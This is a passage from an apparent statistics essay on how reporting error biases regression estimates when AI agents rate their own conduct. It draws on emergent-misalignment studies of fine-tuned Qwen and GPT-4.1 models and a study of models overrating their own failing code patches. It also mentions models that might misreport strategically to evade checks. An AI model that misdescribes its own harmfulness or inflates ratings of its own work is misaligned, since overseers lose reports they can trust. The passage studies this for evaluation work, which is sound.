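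When the rating is the outcome, the bias depends on whether the agent took the predictor into account. The estimated training effect of −0.6 assumes that the agent did not know which training it had received, or did not know that the new training made violations milder. If it knew both, it would shrink its impressions towards 5 under the old training and towards 4 under the new. The average rating in each group would then be correct, and the estimated effect would equal the true effect of −1.

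This can still mislead an evaluator, because the standard error would be 0.094, smaller than the 0.122 that perfect ratings would give. *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) warns that such estimates look more precise than they should, and considers the extreme case. Here, that would be an agent that has no impression of individual jobs and rates every old job 5 and every new job 4. The standard error would be zero, but the estimate would only reflect the agent's prior belief about the training, true or not.

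Nalewaik also found evidence of the bias towards zero in American economic statistics. Early estimates of gross domestic product (GDP) growth vary less than the revised ones. Random error would make them vary more, so the early figures must be missing real movements in the economy. Nalewaik used changes in stock prices to explain three measures of growth after 1984: the early GDP figures, the revised ones, and gross domestic income, which should equal GDP but is calculated from different sources. The combined slope for the early figures was about two-thirds of the slope for the revised figures, which was about two-thirds of the slope for domestic income. If the errors in these outcomes were pure noise, the slopes should have been about the same. Stock prices probably reflect information the statisticians lacked, just as training can affect severity in ways the agent does not detect.

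### How people report their pay

Survey answers about earnings show how close people come to calibrated reporting. In *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (1989), Bound, Brown and colleagues compared workers' answers with records in two data sets. One came from a large manufacturing company, where they interviewed 418 workers in 1983 and 492 in 1987 and checked the answers against detailed payroll files. The other matched a national survey to Social Security records. They treated the records as the truth and analysed the errors in logarithms, which makes them roughly proportional.

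In both data sets, low earners tended to overstate their earnings and high earners tended to understate them. The table shows how much the errors in men's reports of annual earnings would shrink each slope.

| Year and records | Earnings as predictor, if the error were random | Earnings as predictor, actual error | Earnings as outcome, actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982, company | 15% | 8% | 10% |
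| 1986, company | 30% | 24% | 17% |
| 1976, Social Security | 21% | 11% | 19% |
| 1977, Social Security | 22% | 16% | 14% |

The last column would contain only zeros if the errors had been random, and the column before it would contain only zeros if the reports had been perfectly calibrated. The workers fell between these cases, so their errors biased the slope both when the reports were the outcome and when they were the predictor, though by less than a quarter. The company figures may overstate the problem, because pay within one firm varies less than pay in the country as a whole.

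Hourly pay was much less reliable. Bound and colleagues calculated it by dividing each hourly worker's reported annual earnings by reported annual hours. Error made up about two-thirds of the variance, and using hourly pay as a predictor would have shrunk a slope by 67% in 1986. There was no sign of compression that year, but the 1982 estimate, from 141 workers, suggested that a slope with hourly pay as the outcome would shrink by 30%. The workers had not given a best guess of their hourly pay itself. Similarly, an evaluator who builds a harm score by dividing or subtracting a model's ratings should not expect the score to be calibrated just because the ratings are.

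Compression did not explain all the errors in annual earnings either. The 1986 survey overstated the effect of education on earnings by about a third, with each year of schooling adding 2.5% to reported pay and 1.8% to recorded pay. Compression alone would have made the survey understate the effect by 17%. The formulas with a single d did not apply because the reporting errors that year were related to education as well as to earnings.

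### Models that predict their own harm scores

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a similar comparison on language models. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model, on six kinds of harmful examples, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Such training can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. The models then answered 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful).

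Each model also predicted the judge's scores, using the same written scoring guide. In the "blind" condition it saw only the question and predicted the score before answering. In the "shown" condition it read its own answer first. Weckauff and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and kept the most common prediction.

In both conditions, every model overestimated the scores of answers that the judge found harmless and underestimated the scores of those it found harmful. Seeing the answer reduced the error only modestly. Models made the same kind of error whether they described themselves as aligned or misaligned, and also when they rated one another's answers. The model trained on risky financial advice typically gave a 3 to answers that the judge had scored 1.

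Weckauff and colleagues consider the possibility that a model with a malicious character sees harmful advice as normal and harmless advice as odd. But they caution that, without further controls, they cannot distinguish the pattern in the predictions from regression to the mean, the tendency of cases that are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on another. Several quite different raters would produce it:

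- A model that knows nothing about its answers and always predicts 3 overrates every harmless answer by 2 points and underrates every severely harmful one by 2 points.
- A model with a rough idea of the score and a perfectly calibrated prediction also errs upwards on the lowest scores and downwards on the highest.
- Even a model that knows the true harm exactly can appear to compress it if the judge is noisy. If the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.8, answers that the judge scores 2 points above the mean are on average only 1.6 points above it, so a perfect rating looks 0.4 points too low.

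The floor and ceiling of the scale would add to the pattern. The experiment is good evidence that the gap between these ratings and the judge's scores depends on the scores, so an evaluator who used the ratings as an outcome should expect to underestimate differences in judged harm. It does not show what would happen if the ratings were the predictor. That depends on the judge's average score among answers that a model rated 2, among those it rated 3, and so on, but Weckauff and colleagues grouped the answers by the judge's score. They also studied models trained to misbehave, so the amount of compression may differ in ordinary models.

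### Stated confidence

Confidence is the self-rating whose calibration is easiest to check, because an evaluator can collect all the answers to which a model gave a 70% chance of being right and count how many were. Michael and colleagues found that models are overconfident on average, so their stated probabilities are not strictly calibrated. But an evaluator can infer little from that average gap about the slope of the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

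Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% on easy questions, of which it gets 90% right, and 75% on hard questions, of which it gets 50% right. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, it is overconfident by 15 points on average. Its confidence differs by 20 points between the two kinds of question, while its accuracy differs by 40. If an evaluator used confidence to predict something that depends on accuracy, such as how often users correct the model, the slope would be twice as large as it should be. If the evaluator used confidence as the outcome, to estimate how far the model's chance of success falls from easy to hard questions, the estimate would be half the true effect. If the model were overconfident by 15 points on every question, neither slope would be biased.

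The Brier score is not enough to judge the bias either, because it combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. But its confidence never varies, so every slope with confidence as the outcome is zero, and confidence cannot be used as a predictor. To judge the bias when confidence is the outcome or the predictor, an evaluator needs to know how accuracy changes with stated confidence and how much of the variation in accuracy is explained by confidence.

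## Self-ratings as the outcome: when training or prompts change the reporting

Compressed ratings can make a real training effect look smaller, but they cannot create a false one, because the average rating stays the same if the new training leaves severity unchanged. If the training also changes how the agent describes a given violation, however, the ratings can change even when the agent's conduct does not.

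### The gap in average errors

Let Z be the predictor and let the self-rating be the outcome. Because R = T + u,

slope = cov(Z, T + u) ÷ var(Z) = true slope + cov(Z, u) ÷ var(Z)

The last term is the slope we would get by regressing the reporting error itself on Z. Random error makes it zero. In Question A, Z is 0 for the old training and 1 for the new. If a share p of the jobs come after the change, cov(Z, u) equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' average errors, and var(Z) equals p(1 − p). The shares cancel, which leaves

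estimated effect = true effect + (average u after − average u before)

The true effect of the new training is −1. The table shows what the company would estimate under different average errors.

| Average error, old training | Average error, new training | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| −1.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The constant error in the second row cancels out. In the third row, the new training has taught the agent to describe the same conduct in milder terms, so the improvement looks 70% larger than it is. In the last row, the estimated effect has the wrong sign because the old agent played down its violations and the new one reports them almost accurately. The company would conclude that a successful training method had made things worse.

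Collecting more transcripts makes a false finding more likely. Suppose the training has no effect on severity but lowers the average error by 0.2 points, and ratings vary as much within each group as they did with a noise variance of 1. With 1,000 transcripts, a standard test gives a significant effect about 31% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000, it does so more than 99% of the time.

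The formula also covers compression, but in that case the error changes only because the severity does. Statisticians call an error differential if it still depends on Z among cases with the same true value. Differential error can invalidate a test of whether the training had any effect, which would otherwise remain valid even if the estimated size of the effect were wrong.

### Why random assignment does not help

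Random assignment, the usual remedy when two groups might differ in more than the treatment, removes some reporting error. Suppose the agent underrates violations in refund jobs by 2 points and rates all other jobs accurately. If refunds made up 30% of the work before the training change and 60% after it, the average error went from −0.6 to −1.2, and the company sees a false improvement of 0.6 points. If the company had run both versions side by side and assigned jobs to them at random, both would have received the same share of refunds and the false improvement would have disappeared.

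But each version of the agent still writes its own ratings, and it does so after the assignment. For any job, let T₀ and u₀ be the severity and the error if the old version does it, and T₁ and u₁ the same quantities for the new version. The experiment estimates the average of

(T₁ + u₁) − (T₀ + u₀) = (T₁ − T₀) + (u₁ − u₀)

This correctly estimates the training's effect on the ratings, but that effect combines any change in the state being rated with any change in how the model reports it. Randomisation rules out other causes, but it can't separate these two changes because the training caused both. Subtracting a baseline rating from before the training can't separate them either, because it cancels only the error that stays the same.

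Prompts can cause the problem too. Suppose the company adds an instruction to be strict about mistakes to a random half of the jobs. The agent may then break fewer rules but rate each remaining breach higher. These changes could cancel out, so the instruction would seem to have no effect even though it helped. Sometimes changing the wording of the rating question is enough to change the ratings. GPT-5.4 judged the same transcripts under both of Li and colleagues' wordings, and a regression of its answers on the wording would give a slope of more than 84 percentage points.

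### Harmful training and its reversal in GPT-4.1

Vaugrante and colleagues collected the kind of data needed to estimate how large these error gaps are in practice. They fine-tuned the three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano), which means they trained the existing models further on a small set of examples. The examples were either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks solved with insecure code. Both sets produced emergent misalignment. The researchers then tried to undo it by "realigning" each misaligned model on the same questions with correct answers, or on coding tasks with secure code. With the three originals, this made 15 models.

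To get a self-rating, they asked each model in four ways whether it was harmless or harmful. The model chose one of the two words, gave a number from 0 to 10, and said how well statements such as "I regard myself as harmless rather than harmful" described it. For the fourth, indirect method, they told the model that harmless agents always answer in one language, such as French, and harmful agents in another, such as German, then recorded which language it used to answer an unrelated question. They collected 500 answers per method, rescaled them all to run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and averaged the four results.

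Across the 15 models, self-rated harm and the LLM judge's harm scores had a rank correlation of 0.79. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the models on each measure.) The ratings are clearly not arbitrary, but the correlation depends heavily on the extremes, because the original models are low on both measures and the models trained on wrong trivia are high on both. Among the six realigned models, the rank correlation calculated from the published averages is only about 0.41, although six models are too few to make that figure reliable.

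An evaluator asking Question A would want to know how much the realignment helped. For the trivia models, it cut average judged harm from 0.71 to 0.43 and average self-rated harm from 0.62 to 0.14. If we treat the judge's score as T, the average error in the self-ratings went from −0.09 to −0.29. This change of −0.20 makes the improvement look 0.20 larger in the self-ratings (0.48) than in the judge's scores (0.28). For the code models, judged harm fell from 0.39 to 0.24 and self-rated harm from 0.36 to 0.23, so the self-rated improvement of 0.13 is close to the judged improvement of 0.15.

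The agreement disappears when we separate the models by size.

| Model | Change in judged harm | Change in self-rated harm | Gap in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.02 |
| Trivia, mini | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| Trivia, nano | −0.13 | −0.46 | −0.33 |
| Code, full | −0.24 | −0.51 | −0.27 |
| Code, mini | −0.24 | +0.07 | +0.31 |
| Code, nano | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

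For the code models, the self-ratings and the judge's scores agree on average only because the errors of the full and mini versions nearly cancel. The full version's ratings overstate its improvement by a factor of two, and the mini version rated itself slightly more harmful after a realignment that the judge scored as an improvement. Among the trivia models, the full version's ratings were almost exactly right about the change, and the whole discrepancy comes from the two smaller models. Vaugrante and colleagues note that the smaller models' stated intentions and self-ratings recovered while their behaviour stayed more harmful.

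### Whether the two scales can be compared

These subtractions assume that a tenth of a point means the same on both scales, which is only roughly true. The judge's score uses the worst of ten answers to each provocative prompt. The self-rating averages the answers to a general question asked in four ways, and those answers did not agree. The trivia models rated themselves most harmful when they had to choose a word and least harmful when they had to give a number.

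Scoring a model by the worst of its ten answers to a prompt can hide an improvement. Suppose realignment cuts a model's chance of answering a prompt harmfully from 90% to 10%. The chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful falls only from nearly 100% to 65%. A model that accurately described its typical conduct would then report a much larger improvement than the judge found, which could explain part of the gap in the trivia models.

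The whole table is harder to explain this way. Stretching either scale could bring self-ratings into line with judged harm only if the two always rose together, and the code mini model's self-ratings went up while its judged harm went down. The judge also gave the misaligned trivia mini and the realigned trivia nano almost identical average scores, 3.39 and 3.38 out of 5, yet their self-ratings were 0.59 and 0.17. That gap is differential error unless one of them misbehaves much more consistently than the other.

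Some of the error may come from how the researchers scored the answers. When a model's reply in the word-choice or language format fitted neither option, they scored it 0.5. The models trained on insecure code often produced random or unsuitable output, such as code. If a model calls itself harmless in 60% of its replies and produces nonsense in the other 40%, its score on that format is 0.2, even though it never described itself as harmful. In the numerical format, the researchers left out replies without a number, so the average could also change if training affected how often, or in which cases, a model gives no number.

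### Equally harmful models that describe themselves differently

In Weckauff and colleagues' study, the models' predictions of the judge's scores looked compressed, but the researchers found a larger gap when they asked the models about themselves more generally. In one task, they showed each fine-tuned Qwen model two descriptions of AI systems, one clearly aligned (well-behaved and in line with human values) and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. They used 150 pairs, ran each ten times, and varied which description came first.

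| Fine-tuning data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

The model trained on security advice answered harmfully more often than any of the three in the top row, yet it chose the aligned description every time. If an evaluator used this task as the outcome to compare the damage done by legal and medical training data, the medical data would look worse by nearly 100 percentage points, even though the two models behave about equally badly.

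But the result depends on the question. Weckauff and colleagues also used Vaugrante's four formats to ask about "aligned" and "misaligned". The models trained on code, legal and security data scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code had moved by a similar amount on the same question, from 0.05 to 0.40 on average. So these models do report some change when they can give a graded answer. When they have to choose between two portraits, they may pick the closer one, which would hide any change too small to alter the choice. Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have responded to superficial features of the descriptions.

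Their output-recognition task makes that explanation less likely to be complete. For each of the 350 questions, they showed a model the answer it had actually given next to an alternative written by the original Qwen. One answer was harmful and the other harmless. The model had to say which one it would be more likely to produce. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice picked their own answer in 99%, 93% and 88% of the cases where it was highly harmful, but at or below chance where it was harmless. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer in 97% of the cases where it was harmless and 14% of those where it was highly harmful.

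A model that always picked the milder answer, regardless of who wrote it, would claim all its harmless answers and none of its harmful ones. The insecure-code model comes close to this pattern, while the financial model leans strongly the other way. Their reports seem to depend more on a general self-description than on a record of what they did. Weckauff and colleagues suggest something similar for the models that call themselves misaligned. Training on bad advice may push a model towards playing a malicious character, which would describe itself as malicious whether or not the model can access its own internal states. This does not explain why training on legal and security data changes the models' conduct but leaves so much of their self-description intact.

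The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from another company, though less sharply. The versions trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description 95%, 81% and 76% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security and legal data chose the aligned one 99%, 90% and 86% of the time.

The researchers measured the direction in which the Qwen models' internal activations shift between harmless and harmful answers, and the direction in which they shift between aligned and misaligned self-ratings. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every model, and a probe trained to detect one did not reliably detect the other. If the two are separate, training can change one without changing the other. But the activations came from very different tasks (long answers to provocative questions and ratings), which could separate the directions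 even if they share a cause. The researchers call the analysis preliminary.

### A change in ratings with almost no change in behaviour

Weckauff and colleagues also trained Qwen on 600 examples in which an AI assistant claims to be conscious and to have feelings, before training it on bad medical, extreme sports or risky financial advice. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but gave harmful answers about as often. In the formula, the true effect of the extra training is about zero, so nearly the whole estimated effect is the reporting term, cov(Z, u) ÷ var(Z). Because the extra examples were about consciousness, an evaluator would have had little reason to expect them to distort a rating of alignment.

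The order of the training mattered. When the consciousness examples came after the bad advice, both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment decreased, so an evaluator using the ratings would have got the direction of the change right. Examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers by a comparable amount when they came last, so some of the improvement may reflect additional training. Additional training can't explain all of it, because examples about self-awareness did not have the same effect. All three kinds of bad advice in this experiment produce models that readily describe themselves as misaligned. Nobody knows yet whether the ratings would move the same way in models trained on kinds of bad advice that don't have this effect.

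### Large changes and small ones

Self-ratings can still be useful as outcomes. In these two studies, researchers took 12 models, six based on GPT-4.1 and six on Qwen, and made them more harmful by fine-tuning them on bad examples. All 12 then rated themselves worse than the original models had. For GPT-4.1, the average change in self-rated harm was also close to the change in judged harm. Training on wrong trivia raised judged harm by 0.64 and self-rated harm by 0.60, and training on insecure code raised them by 0.32 and 0.34, respectively. The training data contained only trivia, code or advice, with no descriptions of the models as harmful.

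Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that evaluators can usefully question models about their own dispositions during and after fine-tuning, alongside tests of behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues stress that monitoring based on a question like the choice between two descriptions would have passed three harmful models as safe. Both conclusions fit the formula. The estimated effect has the right sign if the true effect is larger than the gap in average errors or in the same direction as it. In the six realignments of GPT-4.1, the gaps ranged from −0.33 to +0.31. The initial damage from the wrong trivia was about twice that size, so gaps like these would be very unlikely to reverse its sign. A developer comparing two reasonable safety methods is usually looking for a much smaller difference, and on this evidence a self-rated difference of 0.2 could easily have the wrong sign.

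Choosing between methods by their self-ratings makes the bias worse. Suppose the company tries ten training methods that all lower real severity by one point. They affect the agent's reporting differently, and the gaps in average errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The method with the lowest self-rated severity will be the one that did most to make the agent's reports milder, and its gap will be −0.77 on average. If the company adopts that method, it will expect an average improvement of 1.77 points, when the real improvement is one point.

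None of these models had an obvious reason to hide anything. Vaugrante and colleagues point out that a model capable of strategic behaviour might misreport selectively even if it could detect its own misalignment. The error gap would then be largest for the training that most needed checking.

### Trends over time

Evaluators can also use self-ratings to track change over time, with the month as the predictor. The term cov(Z, u) ÷ var(Z) is then the trend in the average error, and a single shift in the error can produce one. Suppose the company tracks its agent's self-rated severity from February to August. Real severity stays at 5 throughout, but in June the company moves to a new version of the underlying model that rates the same violations one point lower. If the months are numbered 1 to 7, their variance is 4 and their covariance with the error is −0.86. The slope is therefore −0.21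 points a month, and the fitted line falls by about 1.3 points over the period even though real severity has not changed.

The company could add the model version to the regression as a second predictor. That would absorb the jump in the ratings, but also any real improvement that arrived with the new version, and the company could not separate the two using the ratings alone.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports a prominent trend of this kind. The company wanted to show the public how much of its AI research and development its own models now carry out. It reported that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*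 (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated it on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

The formula applies here because Claude models rated how much Claude models had done, although no individual model rated its own work from memory. The reported rise of at least 25 percentage points equals the true rise plus the change in the raters' average error. If one fixed version of Claude scored both months under the same instructions, any constant overrating or underrating cancels out. If a newer version scored August, the reported rise also includes the difference between the two versions' average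 errors. Readers can't tell which happened from the headline figures of under 1% and 26%.

A fixed rater would not remove every problem. AI agents may leave more detailed records of their work than people do, so a rater could find more evidence of AI involvement in August simply because agents were writing more of the records by then. The result also depends on where the rater draws the line between "collaboration" and "leading", the next category up. Anthropic put more than 90% of its research and development at "collaboration" or above, with 26% at "leading" and none at full autonomy, so more than 64% was at "collaboration". A slightly more generous rater that moved one in ten of those cases up would add more than 6 percentage points to the 26%.

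Error of that size could distort the trend but would not create it, because the raters' average error would have to change by 25 points in six months to explain the entire rise. There is also outside evidence that AI's role in this work has grown. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with extensive access to the company, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

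But the speed of progress can't be converted into the share of work that AI leads, or vice versa. METR also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures such as this one. The evaluators could have people score a sample of each month's tasks, which would show whether Claude's average error had changed.

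## Self-ratings as the predictor: when the error is tied to the behaviour being explained

Question B is whether transcripts with higher self-rated violations lead to more complaints. Random error shrinks that slope and compression can shrink or inflate it, but both only multiply the true slope, so if severity had no effect on complaints, the estimate would still be zero on average. This no longer holds when the agent's reporting error is related to the other causes of complaints.

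### A second term in the slope

Let β be the true slope and write the outcome as Y = a + βT + e. As before, e stands for everything besides severity that affects the outcome, and it is unrelated to T. Then

cov(R, Y) = cov(T + u, a + βT + e) = β × (var(T) + cov(T, u)) + cov(u, e)

Dividing by the variance of the rating gives the general formula for a self-rating used as a predictor:

estimated slope = β × (var(T) + cov(T, u)) ÷ var(R) + cov(u, e) ÷ var(R)

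The first term covers random error, where cov(T, u) is zero, and compression, where it is negative. The second term does not contain β, and it can add to the true slope, cancel it or reverse it.

Bound and colleagues assumed the second term was zero when they compared workers' reported and recorded pay. They call this assumption "partly strategic, partly conventional", because payroll records can show the reporting error but not e. In their data, the first term usually accounted for nearly all the gap between the slopes from reports and from records. An agent rating its own conduct differs from a worker recalling last year's pay, because whatever went wrong in a job can affect both the result and the rating.

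Suppose the agent skips its final check in half of its jobs. Skipping the check leaves mistakes that are unrelated to the company's rules but cause 5 extra complaints. It also makes the agent overlook some of its violations, so it rates their severity 3 points too low. To keep the arithmetic short, let every job have a severity of either 3 or 7, so that the variance is still 4, and let the four combinations of severity and checking be equally common.

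| Final check | True severity | Self-rating | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Done | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Skipped | 3 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Skipped | 7 | 4 | 8.5 |

Whether or not the agent does the check, 4 more points of severity bring 2 more complaints, so the true slope is 0.5. But the jobs with the lowest ratings include many that the agent did carelessly. In the formula, β × var(T) is 2, cov(u, e) is −3.75 and var(R) is 6.25, so the estimated slope is (2 − 3.75) ÷ 6.25 = −0.28. The company would conclude that the violations the agent rates as worst do the least harm. A model's stated belief about being tested could mislead in the same way if whatever makes the model less candid about it also changes its behaviour.

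The second term can also produce a relationship where none exists. Suppose severity has no effect on how many follow-up messages users send. Half the users are angry from the start and send 3 more messages than the others. The agent reads their angry words and rates its own violations 2 points higher. Then cov(u, e) is 2 × 3 ÷ 4 = 1.5, var(R) is 4 + 1 = 5, and the estimated slope is 0.3 messages per point.

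An evaluator can work out how large the problem could be, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the example with staff minutes, u has a variance of 1 and e has a variance of 20, so cov(u, e) lies between −4.47 and 4.47. The correct slope is 2. Random error would give a slope of 1.6, but if u is related to e, the slope could be anywhere from 0.71 to 2.49. If e had a variance of 100, the range would be −0.4 to 3.6. The slope can therefore be most misleading when severity explains the outcome poorly, as it does for many outcomes that matter in safety work, such as rare accidents.

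### Children who undercount their books

Educational researchers often ask children how many books they have at home and use the answer as a measure of family background. In *What Do Books in the Home Proxy For?*, Engzell (2016) argued that much of the answer's power to predict test scores comes from reporting errors that are related to reading ability. For example, a child who seldom reads may not know about most of the books in the house. Many researchers had taken the measure to be accurate because it predicts test scores so well.

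The data came from a 2011 international survey of ten-year-olds. In 40 countries, 197,387 children took a reading test and chose one of five categories for the number of books, from "0–10" to "more than 200". Their parents answered a similar question. About 60% of the children chose a different category than their parents did. Among children whose parents reported 26 to 100 books, 57% of the weakest readers chose a lower category than their parents did, compared with 35% of the strongest.

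Engzell treated the parents' answers as the truth, calculated u and e for each child, and split the bias into the two terms of the formula. In the table, a slope of 0.2 means that each step up in category is associated with a reading score 0.2 standard deviations higher.

| Country | Slope from parents' reports | Bias from the first term | Bias from the second term | Slope from children's reports |
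|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.208 | −0.108 | +0.205 | 0.305 |
| Canada | 0.171 | −0.094 | +0.170 | 0.246 |
| Norway | 0.265 | −0.137 | +0.118 | 0.246 |
| Qatar | 0.180 | −0.130 | −0.025 | 0.024 |

The last column was higher than the first in 21 of the 40 countries, although noise alone in the children's answers should make it lower. The bias from the first term was fairly similar across countries, but the second term varied about twice as much, so comparing the children's slopes would also mislead about where family background matters most. In Norway the two terms nearly cancel, so the result looks accurate even though each bias is about half the size of the slope.

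The second term combines misreporting with a real effect of reading ability on the number of books, because parents buy more books for children who like to read. Engzell estimated the real effect from a separate question about children's books and attributed about three quarters of the second term in the median country to misreporting.

Eriksson, Lindvall and colleagues (2022), in *Higher-achieving children are better at estimating the number of books at home*, dispute the result using the same survey. They found that the better half of readers gave answers 0.16 categories below their parents' on average, and the weaker half only 0.06 below. They conclude that the children's reports generally make the relationship look too weak, and they attribute Engzell's result to errors in the parents' reports. Because some parents are wrong, if two children's parents both report 50 books, the better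 reader's home probably has more, and that child is right to report a higher number.

The first of these findings can be true without contradicting Engzell. Good readers tend to live in homes with more books, where there is more room to undercount and less to overcount. This undercounting depends on the true number of books, so it contributes to cov(T, u), not cov(u, e).

The objection about parents' errors is more serious. Noise in the parents' answers makes their slope too small, and the children's answers pick up the missing part of the relationship, which ends up in the estimate of e. Engzell simulated 10%, 20% and 30% of parents choosing the wrong category. The second term became smaller but remained important at all three rates, though when 30% of parents chose wrongly, the children's misreporting accounted for less than half of it.

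Engzell also had evidence that does not depend on the parents being right. Girls read better than boys at this age but grow up in similar homes, and parents of girls and boys report about the same number of adult books. Yet girls report more books than boys. In the median country, the difference was 2.8 times what Engzell's estimates implied, so girls and boys probably differ in other ways that affect their answers. The evidence that the second term is usually positive is therefore stronger than the evidence about its size.

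Having two reports of the same quantity did not solve the problem. The economists Andreas Ammermueller and Jörn-Steffen Pischke had earlier used the children's answers as an instrument to remove random error from the parents' answers, and their estimates tripled. This method divides the covariance between the children's answers and the outcome by the covariance between the two sets of answers. The link between the children's errors and reading inflates the numerator, and the children's tendency to undercount large collections reduces the denominator. Engzell considers the uncorrected estimates closer to the truth.

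### Models that rate their own code

Unlike children counting books, an agent rates work it produced itself. Khullar and colleagues tested whether this affects the rating. They gave ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI real bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection drawn from open-source software. Each model wrote a patch, a code change meant to fix the bug, and then rated its correctness. The software's own tests showed whether the patch worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

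The models rated patches in three arrangements. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, with no named author. In the second, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply. In the third, the patch appeared in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. The researchers compared ratings of the same patch, so code quality could not explain the difference.

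Models generally rated a patch as more correct when it appeared in their own reply, and the increase was largest for patches that failed the tests. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect. In an online discussion of the results, Khullar and colleagues add that models rating patches in a new conversation were hardly more lenient towards their own than towards those of other models. The bias seems to depend on the model continuing a conversation in which it has already given the patch as its answer.

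The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separate passing patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier reply, and 0.89 when the patch and its rating were in the same reply. These figures come from one comparison using patches by GPT-5, not from an average of the ten models, and the paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating.

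A model may also overrate a wrong patch because the problem is too hard for it, whoever wrote the patch. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this explanation for findings that LLM judges favour their own answers. It compared how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer. Across 37,448 questions, only 51% of the original findings of favouritism remained statistically significant. Problem difficulty does not explain the drop from 0.99 to 0.89, because a model too weak to see the fault would miss it in all three arrangements.

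To see how the drop affects a regression, suppose half of the patches pass. The outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the predictor is the rating. Suppose also that the ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that passing patches average 8 in both arrangements. The table shows the averages for failing patches that would then produce AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.89.

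| | New conversation | Same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of failing patches | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Slope (change in the chance of passing per point) | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| Share of the variance in test results explained | 73% | 43% |
| Chance that a patch rated 7 passes | 96% | 59% |

The slope rises only from 0.148 to 0.165, because two effects of the error nearly cancel. If T is the rating from the new conversation, u is the extra 2.3 points that failing patches receive in the same reply. These points raise low ratings and leave high ones where they are. This compression alone would increase the slope to 0.205. But a patch that fails despite a good rating in the new conversation also gets the extra points, so u is high where e is low, and the second term brings the slope back down to 0.165. An evaluator who looked only at the slope would miss that a given rating reveals less about the patch.

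The errors cancel less well when the ratings were less informative to begin with. Suppose ratings in a new conversation have a variance of 4 and each point adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of passing (an AUROC of about 0.73). Adding 1.6 points to every failing patch would then reduce the slope to zero, and adding 2.3 points would make it −0.05.

Evaluators could easily overlook this bias because they usually test a rater on a fixed set of examples written in advance by people or other models. When Khullar and colleagues used patches that the rater had not written, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, even when they presented the patches as the rater's own earlier replies. An evaluator who fitted the regression on such examples would get the figures in the first column of the table and then apply them to an agent whose ratings follow the second. If the company then accepted every patch rated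 7, it would expect 4% to fail, but 41% would.

Khullar and colleagues tested only short tasks, each with one patch and one rating. In agent runs with many steps, a model might be more committed to its earlier work or might no longer have it in context.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Evaluators often lack a direct measure of harm, such as complaints, so they use an LLM judge's score as the outcome. The judge's mistakes then become part of e. If these mistakes are independent of the agent's, they only increase the standard error. But language models learn from similar text and similar human feedback, so a judge may misread the same transcripts in the same way as the agent. Shared mistakes make cov(u, e) positive and the slope too large.

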